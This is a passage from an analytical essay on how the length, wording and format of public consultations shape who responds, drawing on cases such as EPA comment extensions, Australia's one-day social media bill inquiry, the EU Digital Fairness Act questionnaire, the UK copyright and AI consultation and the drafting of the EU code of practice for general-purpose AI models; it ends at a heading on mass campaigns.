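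In other cases that agencies lost, the short comment period usually came with another sign that officials were not listening. The Labor Department allowed ten days and refused to consider comments on the merits of the rules at issue. The Federal Communications Commission allowed 28 days instead of its usual 90, and had circulated a draft of the final rule internally before the period closed. When the period is 30 days or longer, its length alone seldom decides such a case.

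The Sixth Circuit's test is easier for organisations to meet than for individuals. A trade association can show a court the analysis it had no time to finish. The volunteer who needed 12 weeks is unlikely to sue, and someone who never heard about the rule cannot describe the comment they would have written. Judges can reasonably want evidence of harm before overturning a rule, but the people a short deadline excludes most completely are the least able to provide it.

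### Why an agency might want less time

Some of Balla's interviewees expected agencies to allow longer comment periods for controversial rules, since officials would anticipate many comments. The political scientist Rachel Potter gives a more political explanation in her book *Bending the Rules* (2019). According to Bell's review, also titled *Bending the Rules*, Potter argues that agencies shape their procedures to reduce the risk that the president, Congress or the courts will reject a rule. Potter calls this "procedural politicking" in *Bending the Rules Symposium Response*, and the length of the comment period is one of the tools.

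The argument, which Bunea and Nørbech also summarise, is that agencies set comment periods according to what they expect to hear and from whom. Comments inform the agency, but politicians can also use them to judge who supports a rule. An agency that expects interest groups to back it in front of its political superiors has reason to give them plenty of time. When those superiors are unsympathetic and the relevant groups are hostile, a short period gives opponents less time to organise. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, Potter said that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules as well as setting short periods.

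If Potter is right, which groups lose from a short deadline depends on who runs the agency and whom they consider opponents. An agency might shorten the consultation period because it expects trouble from banks, for example, or from environmental groups. The SEC's refusal to extend the proxy-adviser consultation would fit this account, but it would be explained equally well if the agency wanted to finish quickly and believed everyone had already made their case.

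Such strategic choices also make the effect of time harder to measure. If officials shorten the comment period when they expect many hostile comments, short periods will coincide with heavy responses, and researchers will underestimate how much time matters. If officials lengthen it for important proposals, researchers will overestimate the effect. The Norwegian figure of nine extra participants could be too high or too low. *Feasibility and Feedback*, a conference paper from April 2026, addresses part of the problem with a model in which an agency chooses the content of its proposal and the length of the comment period together. An agency that fears opposition may soften a rule instead of rushing it.

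### Who gets an extension

Organisers can also change the closing date after a call opens. Some of Balla's interviewees worried less about short periods because people could request extensions, but they also said that little was known about how often people do so or when agencies agree.

A comparison by Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, shows how unequal the answers can be. In 2020 the EPA asked for comments on revised drafts of two chemical risk evaluations, one for Pigment Violet 29, a colouring agent, and one for 1,4-dioxane, a solvent that can contaminate drinking water.

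| | Pigment Violet 29 | 1,4-dioxane |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding of the draft | Unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk |
| Original comment period | 30 days | 20 days |
| Who asked for more time | Chemical industry | State and local water agencies, environmental groups |
| EPA's decision | 20 more days | No extension |
| When the EPA decided | 12 days before the deadline | One day before the deadline |
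| How the EPA told people | Email list, press release and website | Phone calls to those who had asked |

The industry ended up with 50 days to contest an unwelcome finding, while the water agencies and environmental groups had 20 days to contest one that probably suited industry. The late answer did further damage, because a group that learns one day before the deadline that it will get no more time has either already rushed its comment or counted on an extension it didn't get.

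Denison, a critic of the EPA's decisions, picked the two cases. The EPA may have had reasons that comparing outcomes does not capture, such as a pressing deadline for one evaluation. Two cases cannot show that the agency regularly favoured industry, and the SEC, under a different administration, refused requests from industry's allies. Together, these examples suggest that the right to ask for more time is most useful to people the agency is inclined to help.

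*Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?* (Batkins, 2015) discusses research suggesting that extensions are associated with later final rules. A company facing a costly rule may therefore want an extension even if its comment is ready. A community group that wants the rule may have to choose between writing a better comment and getting the rule's protection sooner.

### One day in Australia, four weeks in Brussels

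An extreme case in technology policy is the Australian Senate's consultation on a bill to set a minimum age for social media use. The Senate sent the bill to its Environment and Communications Legislation Committee on 21 November 2024. Submissions closed the next day, and the committee asked people to keep them to one or two pages because time was short (*Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, inquiry web page, 2024).

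John Pane (2024), who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, wrote that its invitation arrived by email at 13:45 on the 21st, with submissions due the next day. The group asked whether the date was a mistake, and the committee confirmed that it was not and said it would grant no extensions. Even if the call stayed open until midnight on the 22nd, the group had about 34 hours to respond. In that time, a volunteer with five hours a week would have had about one hour to work on a submission. By comparison, Canada allowed 30 days for its 2025 consultation on AI strategy.

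The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2024) published 107 submissions from organisations and individuals, and may have received more. It held a hearing on 25 November and had to report on the 26th, and Parliament passed the bill before the end of the month. The number of submissions is more than four times the median for Norwegian consultations that typically lasted weeks, but it is weak evidence against the view that short deadlines stop people responding. The bill affected almost every family in the country, and the government had announced the policy well before it introduced the text. Groups that already had a position could condense it into two pages overnight.

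A day is enough for people to declare support or opposition, but hardly enough to study how the bill would work. The page limit made replying easier for everyone, but it also removed the space an expert might have used to explain a problem with checking users' ages. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) called the inquiry a "sham consultation" and expressed no confidence that it could produce anything useful in the time. The organisation had taken part in Senate inquiries since 2016, so it was well placed to react quickly. We cannot tell from the inquiry's published record how many parents, teachers or teenagers would have responded if they had been given a month.

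In the European Union, the argument has been about missing stages of consultation as well as the length of the consultation. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed its digital "omnibus", a package that would amend several laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The Commission had held a four-week call for evidence, which closed on 14 October. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, and it relied partly on earlier consultations on related subjects.

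The same month, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, published findings on three other sets of proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, on companies' sustainability duties (the first omnibus), farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had departed from its own rules on preparing legislation, including those on public consultation, without properly justifying the urgency. The findings did not cover the digital omnibus, for which the Commission had at least held an open call.

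The volunteer had 20 hours over four weeks to respond on rules for privacy, data, cybersecurity and AI. The Commission issued the call before publishing any of the amendments, so respondents had to guess which provisions it would change. The privacy amendments turned out to include a new definition of personal data, which few outsiders could have analysed in advance. People could comment on the text only after the Commission adopted it.

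## How do the wording of questions and the answers on offer affect the result?

Survey researchers test how a question's design affects the answers by giving two random groups different versions of the question. Their experiments show what can go wrong in a consultation questionnaire, but they may overstate the effect there, because people who choose to respond to a consultation are more likely than a random sample to have already made up their minds.

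### How questions steer answers

After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When interviewers read out a list of five issues but let voters name others, 58% picked the economy and only 8% named something else. When interviewers gave no list, 35% said the economy and 43% named an issue that wasn't among the five. An official who leaves an option off a questionnaire therefore can't count on respondents to write it in under "other".

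Small changes in wording can shift answers substantially. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked Americans whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, and 75% of those with an opinion said no. When he asked a similar group whether it should forbid such speeches, only 54% of those with an opinion said yes.

People also tend to agree with statements put to them. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser report that about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. A ministry that asks "do you agree with our proposal?" may gain support in the same way.

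A question can also take a goal for granted. If a ministry asks how it can speed up the use of AI in hospitals, someone who thinks hospitals should wait has to use the answer box to dispute the question. Critics of Canada's 2025 survey on AI strategy made a similar complaint.

Missing background information can have the same effect as a missing option. The European Court of Auditors found that, in the 2018 clock-change consultation, the Commission did not highlight what would happen if neighbouring countries chose different times, or tell people that it would base a legislative proposal on the results immediately afterwards. Some of the majority who wanted to end the clock changes might have answered differently if the questionnaire had mentioned that the time might differ across their nearest border.

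Long or technical questionnaires affect who finishes. The auditors thought most of the 26 questionnaires in their sample were well prepared, but three had more than 50 questions for at least some respondents. In one of those, 4,786 people tried to take part, but the Commission could use only 1,800 replies. In another consultation, on a technical IT subject, the Commission put the same questions to specialists and everyone else, and received 17 replies. In the auditors' survey of participants in the 26 consultations, 31% were dissatisfied because the questions were unclear or too technical. The real figure is probably higher, since the survey missed anyone who had given up.

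Consultations with questionnaires in every official EU language also tended to get more replies. Of the 12 consultations in the sample with the most replies, 11 had a questionnaire in all of these languages, compared with two of the other 14. The Commission may translate more when it expects wide interest, so translation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But before a change of policy in 2017, it published questionnaires only in English for six initiatives that it classed as "major".

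Questions about the respondent can also be an obstacle, particularly if officials write them with companies in mind. The Commission avoided most of this problem in its 2025 questionnaire on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, by asking consumers only simple questions, such as their age group and country. But it asked non-profit groups the same questions as businesses, including the main activity of their "company / group of companies", with choices such as selling goods and manufacturing. This is a small nuisance, since a charity could tick "other". Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up at such questions.

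### The Digital Fairness Act questionnaire

The planned Digital Fairness Act would cover addictive design, hidden advertising by influencers and "dark patterns", which are web designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The European Commission's questionnaire was open from 17 July to 24 October 2025. Shortly before it closed, the commentator Egle Markeviciute argued in *Public consultation for Digital Fairness Act exposes Europe’s survey sore spots* that only people who wanted more regulation could explain their views. By Markeviciute's account, supporters got several options and a text field, while opponents got a single box marked "No actions are needed".

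The questionnaire partly supports this. On most topics, the Commission asked whether the EU should take any new action "to improve the protection of consumers and the functioning of the Single Market". Respondents could tick "No actions are needed", "No opinion / Don't know" or any of three kinds of action: guidance, better enforcement of existing rules, or new binding rules. The question also joined two goals, so someone who thought a rule would protect consumers but harm trade had no accurate answer to choose. The Commission also described dark patterns as "unfair commercial practices" before asking whether any action was needed.

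Two completed copies of the questionnaire show what happened after that first question. In EuroCommerce's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the European retail association argued that existing rules were fit for purpose. On dark patterns, it still got one text box for the guidance it wanted and another for enforcement, and wrote several hundred words in each. Finnish Energy's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), from an energy industry association, has only the enforcement box on that topic, so each "yes" option evidently opened its own box. On video games, both copies stop after the first question, as the questionnaire did for anyone who wanted no action or had no opinion.

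Markeviciute is therefore right about people who wanted no action at all, but many opponents of new rules could choose guidance or enforcement and explain why. The Commission also asked everyone two open questions near the end, whatever they had ticked earlier, and let them attach a document. A separate call for evidence drew 4,325 free-text replies. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, used it to argue that the EU should enforce its existing laws before adding more. CCIA Europe (2025), another technology association, wrote its own paper for the consultation.

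The Commission does not seem to have replied to Markeviciute publicly. The closest it has come is the European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a summary of the results published that December, which confirms that only people who wanted action on a topic got the follow-up questions. It makes little sense to ask people who want no action which action they prefer, but that doesn't explain why they could not have a text box.

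The questionnaire's design probably had little effect on the main results. On dark patterns, 72% of respondents wanted binding rules and 6% wanted no action, but 74% were consumers. These figures exclude 1,594 replies that the Commission attributed to a campaign and analysed separately.

The effect is easier to see in the follow-up questions. The Commission reports that 79% of respondents supported a ban on "drip pricing", the practice of adding unavoidable fees late in a purchase, but that is 540 of the 681 people who had already said they wanted action on pricing. The percentage leaves out the 930 people who had no opinion and the 122 who had said no action was needed, who were the most likely to oppose a ban. If all 122 opposed it, support among people with a view would be 67%, still a majority.

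The order of the topics may also have mattered. No more than 11% of respondents had no opinion on each of the first five topics, but more than half had none on each of the last four. Respondents may have grown tired of the questionnaire, which the Commission expected to take 20 minutes. But the people in the campaign also had no opinion on only those same four topics, so some of the replies that the Commission counted as independent may have followed the campaign's instructions.

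This questionnaire made it easier to support new rules than to oppose them, so framing does not always favour industry. Industry associations had staff who could work around the problem. Individuals who thought new rules unnecessary and were never going to write a position paper had the least room to object.

### Copyright and AI in the United Kingdom

The British government asked for views on copyright and AI between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025. The main question was whether developers should be able to train AI models on copyright works without permission. The government set out four options and said which one it preferred. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Statement of Progress* (2025), from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), reports the support for each option among people who replied online.

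| Option | What it would do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Let developers use any work, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| 3 (government's preference) | Let developers use works unless the owner opts out, with transparency rules | 3% |
| None stated | | 1.5% |

The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

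The questions had several of the features that survey researchers warn about. The first policy question was whether respondents agreed that option 3 was most likely to meet the government's objectives. One objective, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was to ensure that AI developers had access to high-quality material. A songwriter who rejected that aim still had to judge option 3 by it. Respondents could say which option they preferred, and why, only in the next question (UK Intellectual Property Office, 2024). Wilkins (2025), in *UK Government published consultation paper on copyright and artificial intelligence*, counted 47 questions in all.

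None of this won the preferred option much support. People's usual tendency to agree with a proposal is presumably weak when their income depends on the answer. Naming a preference may have helped its opponents by giving them something specific to organise against. Respondents could explain their views in a text box under the online form's question about option 3. Keller (2025), in *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, used the box to defend that option on behalf of the Open Future Foundation.

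The 88% also does not measure public opinion, because most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and more than 3,000 were based on templates that organisations had circulated. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured options 2 and 3. However, some AI companies and researchers also disliked the preferred option, which they considered more restrictive than the rules in other countries.

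About 80 officials read the responses, after the government promised that people, not AI, would analyse them. Ministers then began to call the framing a mistake. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in 2025 that he had "mistakenly" named a preferred option, according to LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row*. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, made the same point to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January 2026. In the committee's transcript, *AI and copyright* (2026), Nandy calls it "a mistake to start with a preferred model".

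On 18 March 2026 Kendall's department announced in a written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the government no longer had a preferred option. The government did not adopt the option that 88% had chosen. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would meet its objectives, so the law stays as it was, as 7% had asked. The government was also under pressure from Parliament, which had been arguing about AI and copyright while the consultation was open.

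The government promised more work, including a summer 2026 consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. In a letter dated 13 October, the chair of the House of Commons committee that covers culture and media was still asking when the consultation would begin (*AI and copyright*, 2026).

The British questions leaned towards a policy that would have helped AI developers, and the Commission's leaned towards consumer protection. In both cases the questions followed the policy that officials were already considering. This framing doesn't seem to have changed which side had the majority in either case, because one group with strong views made up most of the respondents. Framing may matter more when respondents are fewer, more evenly divided or less sure what they think.

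### Closed questions and free text

The British government could publish a figure of 88% because its online form put the same question to everyone. For the emails, officials could say only that they generally reflected the same views. Closed questions also cost less to process. For *Better consultations, better evidence*, a study for the British medicines regulator, Colson and Geeson (2017) interviewed 11 civil servants, a contractor who had processed replies for a government department, and ten people with experience of responding. In many teams, someone copied each emailed reply into a table by hand. On one consultation, several people spent two weeks working full time to remove sensitive information before publication. (Software can now do much of the sorting, though it can also get things wrong.)

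Respondents can use free text to raise subjects that the organiser did not think of. In the section on video games, 652 of the 1,461 people who wanted EU action chose "other" as well as or instead of the measures on the Commission's list. Several consumers wrote that they wanted to keep access to games they had bought, which the listed measures did not cover. Pew's voters gave "other" answers much less often, perhaps because no campaign or strong grievance prompted them.

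Free text also lets people give reasons, which the civil servants in the British study valued more than counts of who was for or against. But it does not make up for a bad question. Many of them admitted that when they had not decided what they wanted to know, they asked vague questions and got vague answers.

In the European auditors' survey, 76% of respondents also appreciated the chance to answer open questions. But far fewer people answer them when the subject is difficult. Near the end of the Digital Fairness Act questionnaire, the Commission asked everyone an open question about how consumer law fits with other EU laws, such as the AI Act, and its summary shows who answered.

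| Type of respondent | Returned the questionnaire | Answered the open question | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 1,289 | 99 | 8% |
| Business associations | 144 | 75 | 52% |
| Large companies | 85 | 35 | 41% |
| Everyone else | 215 | 84 | 39% |

Consumers sent 74% of the questionnaires but only 34% of the answers to this question, while the share from business associations and large companies rose from 13% to 38%. The difference is probably larger than usual because the question was about the overlap between several laws. Consumers wrote plenty on an easier subject, such as games.

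The free text therefore comes from a different set of respondents than the percentages do. The way officials use the text may widen the gap further. The civil servants in the British study said that the most influential replies often came from trade associations, which tended to provide the most evidence in a usable form. Colson and Geeson also approached non-governmental organisations, but none could take part, so the study doesn't include the views of campaign groups.

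The Commission has gradually moved from relying mostly on closed questionnaires to inviting open comments, which has made the substance of the replies much more uneven. In *The who and the what of stakeholder consultations*, Bunea and Chrisp collected about 14,000 responses to 1,200 of its consultations between 2016 and 2019, after this shift had begun. That is an average of only about 12 replies per consultation, although the number depends on the subject and publicity as well as the format.

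Closed questions help people who have little time, if one of the answers fits their view. Free text helps people whose view is not on the list, but it rewards those who can write a good argument, many of whom do so for a living. The auditors recommended general questions for the public and specific ones for specialists, which the Commission had already tried in 11 of the 26 consultations they reviewed. This should mean fewer people give up halfway. It could also steer people away from questions they could answer well. A parent who has spent years managing a child's gaming account may know more about in-game purchases than a lawyer does, but may not choose the specialist version.

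## Do open calls and invited meetings bring in different groups?

An organiser who dislikes the mix of people answering an open call can send invitations instead. Norwegian ministries combine the two by inviting organisations to consultations that anyone may answer. Invitations can bring in groups that would not have answered an open call, but they also let officials ask only the people they already know. Two studies of the European Commission seem to disagree about which approach reaches a wider range of groups.

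### Two studies of the Commission

*Countering Bias?*, a 2019 conference paper by Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger, examined 368 major Commission initiatives from 2011 to 2016. The Commission had published an impact assessment report on each initiative describing whom it consulted, and the researchers used these reports to record which kinds of participant took part in four consultation formats. A kind of participant counted as present whether it sent one reply or a hundred. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each kind took part.

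| Kind of participant | Open online consultation | Stakeholder conference | Meeting with officials | Online consultation by invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 90% | 75% | 61% | 81% |
| Public authorities | 92% | 82% | 66% | 48% |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 66% | 51% | 34% | 24% |
| Individual citizens | 66% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Trade unions | 20% | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| Others | 73% | 65% | 49% | 19% |
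| Number of cases | 225 | 114 | 175 | 21 |

Open online consultations were the most inclusive format. Every type of group except trade unions took part most often in them, and the trade union figure comes from just 21 cases. The result held when the researchers controlled for the type of policy. Business and NGOs both took part more often in open consultations than in conferences or meetings, but the gap between them was about 25 percentage points in all three formats.

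Fraussen, Albareda and Braun (2020), in *Conceptualizing consultation approaches*, looked at 41 EU laws passed in 2015 and 2016 and the 2,617 organisations the Commission consulted while preparing them. For 19 of the laws, the Commission used only closed formats, such as expert groups and workshops. For another 19, it combined these with an open consultation, which the researchers call a hybrid approach. It used open consultation alone for only three, too few to include in the main comparison.

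The study measured diversity by the business share of the organisations consulted, counting firms, business associations and professional associations as business. The average was 36% for the closed approach and 61% for the hybrid one. After controls for media coverage, political disagreement and the Commission department in charge, the difference shrank to 18 percentage points and was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

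In a later blog post, *Evidence from the European Commission*, Fraussen, Albareda and Braun (2021) wrote that closed approaches appeared to be more diverse and less dominated by business. They were more careful in their original paper, where they cautioned that closed approaches are not necessarily more balanced, because public authorities often dominate them.

### How much the definitions explain

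Suppose an expert group consists of 28 national officials and two firms, while an open call on the same law draws 60 firms, 20 public authorities, 15 NGOs and five trade unions. The expert group is more diverse by Fraussen and colleagues' measure, because business makes up 7% of its members and 60% of the open call's respondents. But the open call is more diverse by Binderkrantz and colleagues' measure, because it includes four kinds of participant rather than two. The stakeholder diversity index is 1.1 for the group and 2.4 for the call.

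Some real cases came close to this. Of the 35 organisations the Commission consulted on a directive about accessible public websites, only two were business groups. The expert group consisted entirely of public authorities and institutions such as universities and hospitals.

Hybrid approaches also involved more organisations in Fraussen and colleagues' sample, averaging 175 per law compared with 45 for closed ones. The more organisations take part, the more likely it is that at least one is an NGO, even if NGOs are no larger a share. Open calls therefore look more inclusive when judged by which groups are present, but meetings where officials mostly talk to other officials do better on keeping the business share low.

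The two studies also covered different formats. Binderkrantz and colleagues did not record who sat in expert groups and similar restricted forums, although the Commission used these in about 60% of their cases. Fraussen and colleagues included expert groups but left out individual citizens, who took part in two thirds of the open consultations in Binderkrantz and colleagues' study and in almost none of the other formats. Fraussen and colleagues also left out private meetings with officials, where business may be much more dominant. According to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026), campaigners found that 84% of the 2025 meetings held by 13 commissioners involved in the Commission's simplification agenda were with business groups and 7.8% with civil society.

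These differences probably explain most of the disagreement. Both studies suggest that open calls attract a lot of businesses, and neither shows that invitations bring in more citizen groups. Fraussen and colleagues found few in either approach. For a law on insurance sales, they found that business made up 77% of the organisations in the open consultation, 42% of those at the workshop and 12% of the expert group. For a law on gas appliances, it made up 81% of the open consultation and 34% of the expert group.

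Neither study can show that the format caused these differences. Officials may choose closed formats for laws that mostly concern governments. For example, the Commission discussed a regulation on consumer price indices only with experts from national authorities, but an open call on that subject might not have interested many firms either. The business share varied much more among closed approaches than among hybrid ones (a standard deviation of 32 percentage points against 12), as one would expect if that share depends mainly on whom officials invite.

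Another approach is to ask participants whether the system favours insiders. *Designing stakeholder consultations* (Bunea, 2017) used replies to the Commission's 2012 and 2014 consultations on its own consultation practices. Bunea found no systematic difference between how policy insiders and outsiders rated the system, and where they differed, insiders were more critical. Bunea concludes that the Commission's rules seem to have reduced bias, since insiders would have little to complain about if the rules protected their privileges.

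That interpretation is reasonable, but insiders might also be more critical because they answer more consultations and notice more faults. The survey misses organisations that never reply, so Bunea's result is better evidence of how participants feel about the system than of who takes part.

### Who informs EU agencies

Specialised EU agencies help to write and apply the rules for banks, medicines, chemicals and other sectors. Beyers and Arras (2019), in *Who feeds information to regulators?*, studied 358 public consultations that ten of these agencies held in 2013 and 2014. The regulated industries made up 58% of the participants, other businesses 14%, public authorities 12% and experts 11%. Only 5% were non-business groups, such as NGOs and trade unions. These groups were absent from 70% of the consultations, while the regulated industry was absent from 7%.

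Regulated companies and their associations made up 86% of participants at the banking and energy agencies, but 29% in food safety. Beyers and Arras suggest that this difference may depend partly on who has access to the relevant information. Consumer groups and independent scientists can test food, but a bank holds most of the information regulators need about its assets.

Nine of the agencies also had permanent advisory committees, whose members they chose. Non-business groups made up 12% of committee members, more than twice their share in the open consultations. The committees were more diverse than the consultations at six agencies, about as diverse at one, and less diverse at the aviation and food safety agencies. The banking authority had the largest gap, with a stakeholder diversity index of about 1.25 for its consultations and 3.8 for its committee.

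This seems to support invited formats, but the law requires most of these committees to include people from outside the regulated industry, and an official who can invite anyone has no such obligation. A place on a committee also doesn't give a consumer group the staff or technical knowledge that the companies on it have.

Beyers and Arras also found that the mix of participants did not measurably differ between consultations that asked set questions and those that invited free comments. The length of the consultation, which averaged 80 days, made no measurable difference either. But their model predicted that non-business groups would be 9% of participants when an agency was seeking early policy advice, compared with 3% when it was working out how to apply an existing law. Plain language had a similar but less certain effect, with a predicted share of 7% for the simplest announcements and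 2% for the most complex. Even at the higher predicted shares, non-business groups would be a small minority.

### The code of practice for AI models

The EU combined open and closed formats to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are the basis of products such as ChatGPT. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to document these models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as serious threats to public safety.

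The code explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the law. The Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice that the European Office of Cyprus republished.

The process began on 30 July 2024, when the European AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, opened a public consultation that received almost 430 submissions. At the same time, it invited applications to join a "plenary", an online assembly that would comment on successive drafts. Applications closed on 25 August, so anyone away for most of August could easily have missed the call.

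The AI Office set different entry requirements for different groups in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024):

| Applicant | What it had to show |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Existing or planned operations in the EU |
| Other company or industry association | The same, plus a legitimate interest in the code |
| Civil society or rightsholder group | An establishment in the EU, a legitimate interest, and that it represented the people affected |
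| Academic, independent expert or expert organisation | Relevant expertise, with no need to be in the EU |

An American company still planning its European launch could join, but an American consumer group without a European office could not unless it qualified as an expert organisation. The AI Office advised organisations that did not represent a wider group to work through one that did. Participants were unpaid, which is a bigger obstacle for volunteers than for people whose employers pay them to attend.

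Even under these rules, nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Thirteen independent experts, also unpaid, chaired or vice-chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. People outside the plenary could answer the initial consultation, but the chairs asked only plenary participants and observers for comments on the drafts.

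Model developers could take part in everything open to other members, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* that the invited companies included OpenAI, Google and Meta. The European Commission said in its announcement, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), that the discussion would follow Chatham House rules, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Other plenary members would receive high-level minutes.

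Everyone else spoke to the chairs in the much larger working-group meetings. The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build products on other firms' models until the third draft, in March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

### Sixty days in three parts

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Days allowed |
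|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |

The three periods add up to 60 days, the length American guidance recommends for a single proposed rule. But members had to read a new text each time, and the longest period ran over Christmas and New Year. A volunteer with five hours a week would have had ten hours for the first draft. The working groups began discussing that draft four days after publication.

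The chairs were also short of time. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and released the second draft three weeks after comments closed. In their opening statement to that draft, they said they had concentrated on clarifications, essential details and proportionality because of the "short timeframe". In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that improving the code would require more time for consultation.

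The AI Office had justified a "streamlined" process by citing the nine months allowed for the code. The third draft appeared about three weeks later than planned, and the final code came out in July 2025 instead of May. The Commission had announced that the third round would be the last, so there was no further general call for written comments in the extra months after March.

### The complaints and the Commission's reasons

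In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published a report on the drafting, based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, as Euronews (2025) reported. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta's paper is good evidence of what the company wanted, but it doesn't show that the workshops caused any later change, since Meta could have sent it to the Commission without them.

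That June, the same groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, which they alleged had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The AI Office had said in its original call that contractors might help consolidate the comments, so a conflict of interest could matter even if the consultants wrote none of the code.

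At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a small number of leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end. The deadline for comments on the third draft had passed three months before they wrote this.

The Commission's main justification was that model developers were the code's "main addressees", a phrase it used when it opened the applications (European Commission, 2024). The AI Act gives this some support, since Article 56 says the AI Office may invite all developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The Commission also relied on the minutes to keep the workshops transparent. When the final code came out, EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened it, according to the Pakistani newspaper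 Dawn.

After a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, the European Ombudsman has since asked the Commission to clarify possible discrepancies between the code and the AI Act. That case concerns the code's content, so it doesn't settle whether the workshops were fair. The AI Office again combined an open consultation, eligibility checks and expert chairs for its next code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which it began drafting in late 2025.

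### When is separate access justified?

The main argument for separate access is that the companies know most about what complying would involve. One EU agency official told Beyers and Arras that talking to the regulated industry provided "a real world perspective". An AI developer knows, for example, how long a safety test takes on its largest model and which security measures would make it hard for its engineers to work. Without this information, the chairs might have written requirements that were impossible to meet or did very little.

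The argument applies only to questions that the companies know more about than others do. Developers know what a safety test costs, but they can't judge better than writers whether a copyright policy protects writers. The first workshop nevertheless covered both copyright and risk assessment.

Someone also has to be able to check what the companies say. Beyers and Arras point out that regulated companies have an incentive to provide information that helps their case and withhold what doesn't. Doctors' associations can correct a drug company's account of side effects, and renewable energy firms can correct an oil company's account of environmental costs. The chairs of the AI code were experts and could do some of this checking, but other plenary members could help only if they knew what the developers had claimed. If the minutes recorded that developers were worried about the cost of outside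 testing but gave no figure, nobody could dispute the claim.

Confidentiality is a weak reason for keeping details of these workshops private. Rival developers attended them together, so companies were unlikely to reveal valuable trade secrets. One-to-one meetings, or written evidence with the sensitive parts removed before publication, would protect secrets better.

Other groups also need a chance to reply to the developers. The developers met the chairs before there was a draft, much as American industry met the Environmental Protection Agency before the agency proposed its air-toxics rules. In the second round, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the deadline for written comments was 15 January and the developers' workshops took place the following week. The companies could therefore respond to other members' criticisms, while those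 members had to wait for a summary meeting on 27 January or for the next draft in March.

Another argument for separate access is that the code was voluntary and would achieve little if no major developer signed it. This is a good reason to negotiate with the companies, and the AI Office planned to let them say at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the code. But the argument doesn't depend on who holds the information, and it gives developers a reason to threaten not to sign, a threat no consumer group or author could make.

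The AI Office could have kept the workshops and still dealt with most of these problems by publishing the developers' factual claims without naming the companies and keeping written comments open for a week or two after each workshop.

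## What happens to mass campaigns and AI-written comments?

Web forms let people send a comment with almost no effort if somebody else writes it. A campaign group reads the proposal, drafts a letter and emails its supporters a link. Each supporter types a name, perhaps adds a sentence and clicks a button, and the group's website sends the letter to the agency. The group has to notice and understand the proposal only once, however many supporters it has.

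Mass campaigns concentrate comments in a few dockets. In *Public Pressure*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord counted the comments on Regulations.gov between 2005 and 2020. Campaigns targeted only 816 of the 42,426 rulemaking dockets that agencies opened for comment, but those 816 drew about 58 million comments, 99% of the total. Nearly all were form letters. The Clean Power Plan, President Obama's main rule on emissions from power stations, drew almost 4.4 million comments.

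### Who organises the campaigns

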